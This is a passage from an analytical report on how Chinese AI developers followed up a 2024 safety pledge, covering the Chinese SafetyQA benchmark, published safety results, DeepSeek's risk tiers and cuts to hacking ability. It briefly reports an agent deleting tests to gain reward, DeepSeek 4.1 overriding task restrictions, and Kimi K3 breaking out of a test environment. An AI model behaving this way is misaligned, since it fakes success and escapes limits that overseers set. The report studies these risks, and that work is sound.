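The test has 2,000 questions, each in open-ended and multiple-choice form. They fall into seven main categories, 27 subcategories and 103 narrower topics. Theoretical safety knowledge makes up 29.5 per cent, legal and regulatory compliance 27.5 per cent, and prejudice and discrimination 22.6 per cent. The rest cover rumours, physical and mental health, ethics, and insults and hate. Language models drafted the questions from collected source material. The team then checked the answers with other models and search engines, removed easy questions, and had human experts review the rest. Every question needed a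 single answer that would not change over time. The team left out political and ideological questions to avoid controversy, although Chinese regulators care a great deal about how chatbots answer them.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model answers *c* of *N* questions correctly and leaves *n* unattempted, then

Correct = *c* / *N*, and Correct given attempted = *c* / (*N* − *n*).

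The overall mark, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2*c* / (2*N* − *n*). A model that gets 1,000 of the 2,000 questions right, gets 600 wrong and leaves 400 unattempted scores 50 per cent for correct answers, 62.5 per cent for correct answers among those attempted, and 55.6 per cent overall. An unattempted question counts half as much against the model as a mistake. Alibaba's test rewards knowledge much more than caution, whereas CAICT's Safety Score from 2024 counts a refusal as a success and would have given the same model 70 per cent.

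Only three of the 38 models the team tested scored above 60, which it treated as the pass mark. The table gives selected F-scores.

| Model | Developer | Overall | Law and regulation | Theoretical safety knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 73.1 | 69.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 63.5 | 62.9 | 56.3 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | ByteDance | 63.1 | 63.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 59.4 | 52.6 | 62.0 |
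| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu | 57.8 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | DeepSeek | 55.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 47.9 | 40.9 | 62.0 |

An American model came first in a test built around Chinese law. The two best Chinese models beat GPT-4o on law and regulation but did worse on theory, which suggests that Chinese developers had given their models more local legal material. The scores for insults and hate, the smallest category, are much less meaningful because it has only 32 questions. Doubao's lead of more than nine points over Qwen-Max there is a difference of three answers.

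Models almost always attempted an answer and were overconfident when they were wrong. They did much better on the multiple-choice version, so they often seemed to have the knowledge but be unable to produce it unprompted. The team also asked several models to reconsider 500 of their answers. This improved scores by less than 5 per cent and made OpenAI's o1 models worse, because models often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Giving models documents to consult helped, so a company that wants accurate legal answers would do better to connect its chatbot to the text of the law than to have it reconsider its answers.

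Tan and colleagues also gave seven models risky Chinese prompts and found that those with higher test scores usually answered more safely. This may only mean that stronger models do better on both. Chinese SafetyQA doesn't test whether a model that knows the law on explosives will still help someone break it.

The paper isn't good evidence that the pledge prompted research at Alibaba. The newest models in the test date from the autumn of 2024, so the team must have done much of the work before Alibaba signed in December. The test's format comes from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of general knowledge that Alibaba had already adapted into Chinese. CAICT may have helped choose the legal and regulatory topics, which are closer to its expertise than to Alibaba's. Alibaba was also grading its own model, which came second. But unlike CAICT, which has not published its question bank, the team published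 its data, so anyone can repeat the test.

### Other joint work

CAICT and companies have produced at least four other joint works that outsiders can trace. Together with Chinese SafetyQA, they divide by subject as follows:

- General frameworks for trustworthy AI: three works, written with JD, with SenseTime, and with Ant Group and Tsinghua
- Forbidden content in a model's reasoning: one, the test of DeepSeek's R1 with Ant Group
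- Knowledge of safety and law: one, with Alibaba

None of the five papers is mainly about deception, loss of control or weapons. Five papers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and CAICT researchers may have co-written others that are harder to find. But the subjects match what CAICT could offer a company, which is knowledge of regulation and a recognised name on an assessment. A company that wanted help with research on deception would have had less reason to go to CAICT, which in early 2026 was recommending methods from foreign laboratories.

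JD's paper with CAICT came out more than three years before the pledge, which JD did not sign. SenseTime's report also came before the pledge. Companies were therefore willing to work with CAICT on safety without having signed it.

### Test results that companies publish

Signatories promised openness to the public, so their published test results are a fairer measure than what they sent to CAICT. SemiAnalysis made the widest count and found a safety result for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases. Its researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, the Arabic news site Arab48 reports. They read model cards, release notes and technical reports, and counted a result only if it gave a figure or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks or dangerous abilities. They excluded general claims that a company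 had evaluated its model.

The safety results came out at or before launch for only nine of the 31 releases and after launch for the other 22. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

The figure of 3.6 per cent makes Chinese developers look somewhat worse than they are. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its smaller versions, so a company that tests its flagship and then releases nine smaller models gets a share of 10 per cent. SemiAnalysis warned against using the shares to rank companies, because companies name and count versions differently, and stressed that they may have run tests without publishing them. It gave no comparable figure for American developers.

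Seven of the nine companies in the count signed the pledge, either directly or through a subsidiary. Moonshot and StepFun did not. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would be more useful than the total, but the comparison would have to separate releases before and after December 2024 and count each model family once.

DeepSeek is one signatory that has published results. In its own evaluation, its R1 and V3 models scored slightly above average for safety in a comparison with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *DeepSeek Flags Safety Bypass Risks in Open AI Models*, a report on Parameter, a minor technology site. DeepSeek also disclosed unflattering results. It rated R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls, and every model gave more harmful answers under jailbreak attacks. But the comparison includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February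 2025, a month after R1, so people deciding whether to install R1 at launch could not have seen the evaluation.

### Safety research before and after the pledge

Chinese research on frontier safety was growing before the pledge. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 technical papers a month over the six months before May 2024, a substantial share of them by 11 research groups. More papers in 2025 would therefore not show that the pledge worked.

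Papers published just after the signing are more informative. Concordia AI's newsletter on the first quarter of 2025 highlighted seven technical papers on Chinese safety research. Most came from universities and state laboratories. Researchers from two Chinese companies, Alibaba and the social network Xiaohongshu, had each co-written one. Of the two companies, only Alibaba had signed the pledge.

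Both company papers study how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Alibaba's researchers had two strong models debate a question so that a weaker model could learn from the arguments. The weaker model then gave better feedback for training a stronger one, especially when several small models worked together. The Xiaohongshu paper, written with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests whether a person who can't judge a very advanced answer directly can still judge a criticism of it, or a criticism of that criticism. In the experiments, people often found judging criticisms easier and were more accurate, but current AI models struggled to criticise their own work in the same way.

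Research on debate and on weak supervision of strong models did not come from CAICT, whose reports to companies had contained little about supervising AI that exceeds human ability. OpenAI's researchers had worked on both years earlier. Alibaba's paper appeared within weeks of the signing, too soon for the pledge to have prompted it, and Huang Fei, who co-wrote it, had also co-written a study of Chinese models' values in 2023. Alibaba was continuing its existing research, and Xiaohongshu did comparable research without signing the pledge.

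#### Reward hacking at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, a problem that affects its own products more directly. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a numerical reward for success. Reward hacking occurs when the model gets the reward without doing the task. For example, a coding agent rewarded when a program passes its tests might delete the tests. The risk is greater with agents because they can change files and run software. In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking in agents.

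A month later the safety company Fangcun found cases in which DeepSeek's version 4.1 put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, told the Global Times that reinforcement learning can lead models to strategies their developers did not expect. In a closed environment with clear rules, developers usually welcome such strategies as a gain in ability, but in real use the same strategies may take a model past limits that people have set. The model might have been worse without DeepSeek's methods, so Fangcun's finding doesn't show that they failed.

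Of the signatories' known research, this work by DeepSeek probably comes closest to the "uncontrollable elements" in agents that the December 2024 pledge mentions. DeepSeek also had a strong commercial reason to do it, because customers don't want an agent that only pretends to finish its work.

#### ByteDance's new department

In October 2026, Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit, announced a separate department for model alignment and preparedness. Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The Responsible AI team and part of the team that builds chat models are moving into it, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. The department will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, build safeguards and monitor risks. Its main concerns are agent safety and misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

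Seed is looking for ten researchers, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and has promised the department computing power and other resources comparable to those of teams that build frontier models. It also plans to have outside institutions check its work, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The computing power could matter more than the ten jobs, since a safety team can't test or retrain a large model without it. Outsiders will find it hard to verify that Seed has kept this promise unless the department publishes research.

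Chinese press reports describe Seed as the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate department of this kind, and say that other developers mostly handle safety within general compliance. If that is right, none of the other model developers that signed the pledge had set one up in the 22 months since December 2024. They may still have met the pledge, because it asks for specialist safety teams and a compliance team could count as one. Seed is also outside Volcano Engine, the part of ByteDance that signed.

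Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that July, supports this description. It finds that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority in its own right. Several people Asia Society spoke to blamed American chip restrictions, which leave laboratories with less computing power for safety testing. They may be right, but the argument also suits companies that want the restrictions lifted. Seed's decision suggests that a large company can find the computing power when it thinks safety is important to its products.

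### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, the kind of document that CAICT had pointed signatories towards in early 2025. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each unreleased model with existing ones to place it in one of three tiers in each area (Liu 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*).

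| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the best models that companies offer only through controlled services | Extra analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
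| L3 | Equal to or above those best models | The committee's approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

DeepSeek tests models intended for open release without the filters it uses in its own chatbot, because those filters don't come with the weights. It also separates a model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so, which CAICT doesn't do in its risk ratings. DeepSeek says it will not release a model if it judges the risk unacceptable, a rule that the December 2024 pledge doesn't include.

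The scheme's weakness is that its tiers shift as other companies release models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. (These scores are invented.) A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 85, a DeepSeek model that scores 82 falls into L1, even though it is far better at hacking than the model that needed approval. DeepSeek could reply that attackers would already have the stronger model, so its own release would add little danger. That is a reasonable argument about one release, but if every developer follows it, each can use the others' releases to justify its own while open models become steadily more dangerous.

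Fixed red lines would prevent this, but DeepSeek says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell when a model has crossed one, and the safety margin for an L3 model is recorded only internally.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law, products and model development, and can invite outside experts. The committee reflects regulation more than the pledge. MIIT's ethics review measures of April 2026 require such committees, and DeepSeek's has almost the same name as the one in the measures. The policy's four risk areas and its use of the word "systemic" closely match the European Union's 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. CAICT may have encouraged the policy, but DeepSeek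 published it more than 20 months after CAICT's deadline for replies.

The policy also came late by international standards. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published or updated fuller safety frameworks. The institute, an American non-profit, found that these had "weak teeth" too, since they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. DeepSeek's summary also lacks numerical thresholds and independent audits, but it is clearer about who decides, at least for open releases.

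### Holding back hacking ability

Several Chinese developers changed what they released in 2026 because of concern about hacking. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing its weights in August.

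Moonshot, which did not sign the pledge, gave the most detailed account. It removed cyber-related data from the training material and reinforcement-learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general programming skills. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these precautions. The failure rate therefore doubled, but the model still outscored its predecessor. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* notes that nobody has independently verified these figures.

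Ding and Anderson connect the changes to the government. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. This is a stronger incentive than a voluntary pledge, but the dates fit only some of the cases. Z.ai acted two months before the proposal. Moonshot announced its model the week after, but must have decided earlier, because a developer can't remove data from a model's training in a week. It may have expected the rule, or reacted to trouble with its own products. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

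The table sets these cases beside the research described above.

| Organisation | Signed in December 2024? | Public step since then | Other likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Paper on supervising stronger models, January 2025; flagship model without weights, 2026 | Earlier research; export proposal; commercial interest |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes, and Seoul | Staged release of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | The model's own ability; American scrutiny |
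| ByteDance | Through Volcano Engine | Safety department, October 2026 | Demand for reliable agents |
| Tencent | Yes | Reduced cyber functions, November 2026 | Export proposal |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Risk policy, December 2026 | MIIT's ethics measures; foreign rules |
| Xiaohongshu | No | Paper on supervising stronger models, March 2025 | Research interest |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | Risk framework and tests of 18 models, July 2025 | Its own safety programme |
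| Moonshot | No | Cyber data removed from training, October 2026 | Export proposal; earlier incidents |

The best evaluation of severe risks in the table came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that was not among the signatories. With Concordia AI, it checked 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed its red lines or warning levels. According to AI Frontiers, the laboratory used Inspect, test software from the British AI institute. AI Frontiers also reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, remarked on how close the laboratory's work was to British and American practice.

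Most of the signatories' steps in the table date from the second half of 2026, more than 18 months after the signing. If the pledge had directly caused them, some would probably have come sooner. The timing fits better with later changes, as models had become much better at hacking by then and governments had started to respond.

### How to check a pledge properly

A list of known examples like these favours companies that attract press coverage, so it can't replace a systematic check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide a better method in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examines 16 companies that promised the American government in 2023 and 2024 to meet eight safety commitments.

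The team used the commitments' own wording to write 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations. It then searched documents that the 16 companies had published before the end of 2024, and scored each company 1 on a question if it found sufficient evidence and 0 if it didn't. OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent, Apple lowest at 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

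A zero means that the researchers found no proof of action, though the company may still have acted. Companies may have good security reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues accepted this limit because they were measuring what the public can verify. They recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business, and require companies to report what they did, for instance six months after signing.

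The Chinese pledge falls short on all three points. It also needs stricter questions on research. One of the 30 questions about the White House commitments asks only whether the company "advances AI safety research", and almost any large developer could pass on the strength of one paper. A rubric for the Chinese text might look like this (the questions are examples, one for each commitment):

| Commitment | Question | Sufficient evidence |
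|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Has the company named the leader responsible? | A name or post in a public document |
| Testing | Did experts attack the latest model before release? | A dated result for a named model |
| Data | Does the company look for poisoned training data? | A description of the method |
| Infrastructure | Does it run regular penetration tests? | A dated summary or an outside certificate |
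| Transparency | Does it publish the latest model's limitations and risks? | Documentation for that model |
| Research | Has it published work on the risks of agents or robots? | A paper with methods and results |

One round of scoring shows only where companies stand. To find out whether the pledge changed anything, researchers would have to score the companies as they were just before 24 December 2024 and again later, and do the same for developers that didn't sign. If S stands for the signatories' average score and N for the non-signatories', then

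Effect = (S after − S before) − (N after − N before).

Suppose signatories' average score rose from 2 to 4 points out of 6 and non-signatories' from 1 to 3. Both groups gained two points, so the estimated effect is zero, even though signatories scored higher on both dates. If non-signatories had risen only from 1 to 2, the estimate would be one point. Subtracting the non-signatories' gain from the signatories' removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as MIIT's ethics measures or the general fear of AI hacking.

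The method would still have problems in China. Most leading developers signed the pledge, and if the comparison group were Moonshot, Baichuan and StepFun, one company's change of policy could swing the result. Non-signatories also read CAICT's reports and can enter its tests, so the calculation would measure the effect of signing but not the rest of CAICT's influence. Researchers would also need the 2024 versions of company documents, and companies often change or delete such pages.

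### Two views of compliance

Observers have disagreed about how seriously to take these promises. In spring 2025 Concordia AI wrote that CAICT's active follow-up signalled serious intentions to implement the pledge. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, because CAICT had set a deadline, asked for specific information and produced something from the replies. Many voluntary pledges have no follow-up, and according to Wang and colleagues, the Biden White House set up no mechanism to monitor the one it obtained.

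AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. By that account, Zhipu's framework, which was due by February 2025, was at least eight months late.

The two judgements are compatible because they concern different pledges and different actors. CAICT may have wanted real implementation without getting it from the companies. The Seoul commitments are also easier to break because they require a particular document by a particular date, whereas a company can satisfy most of the Chinese pledge with measures it already had. A company that signed both could therefore breach the Seoul commitments while remaining in good standing under the Chinese pledge.

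Concordia AI was optimistic because of what CAICT might do with the replies, but the generic summaries of July 2025 weakened that case. AI Frontiers' finding is also dated, because Chinese developers did more in 2026 than they had when it was published. Neither shortfall is unique to China. Companies averaged only 53 per cent on the White House commitments, although most are American and many publish far more about safety than Chinese developers do.
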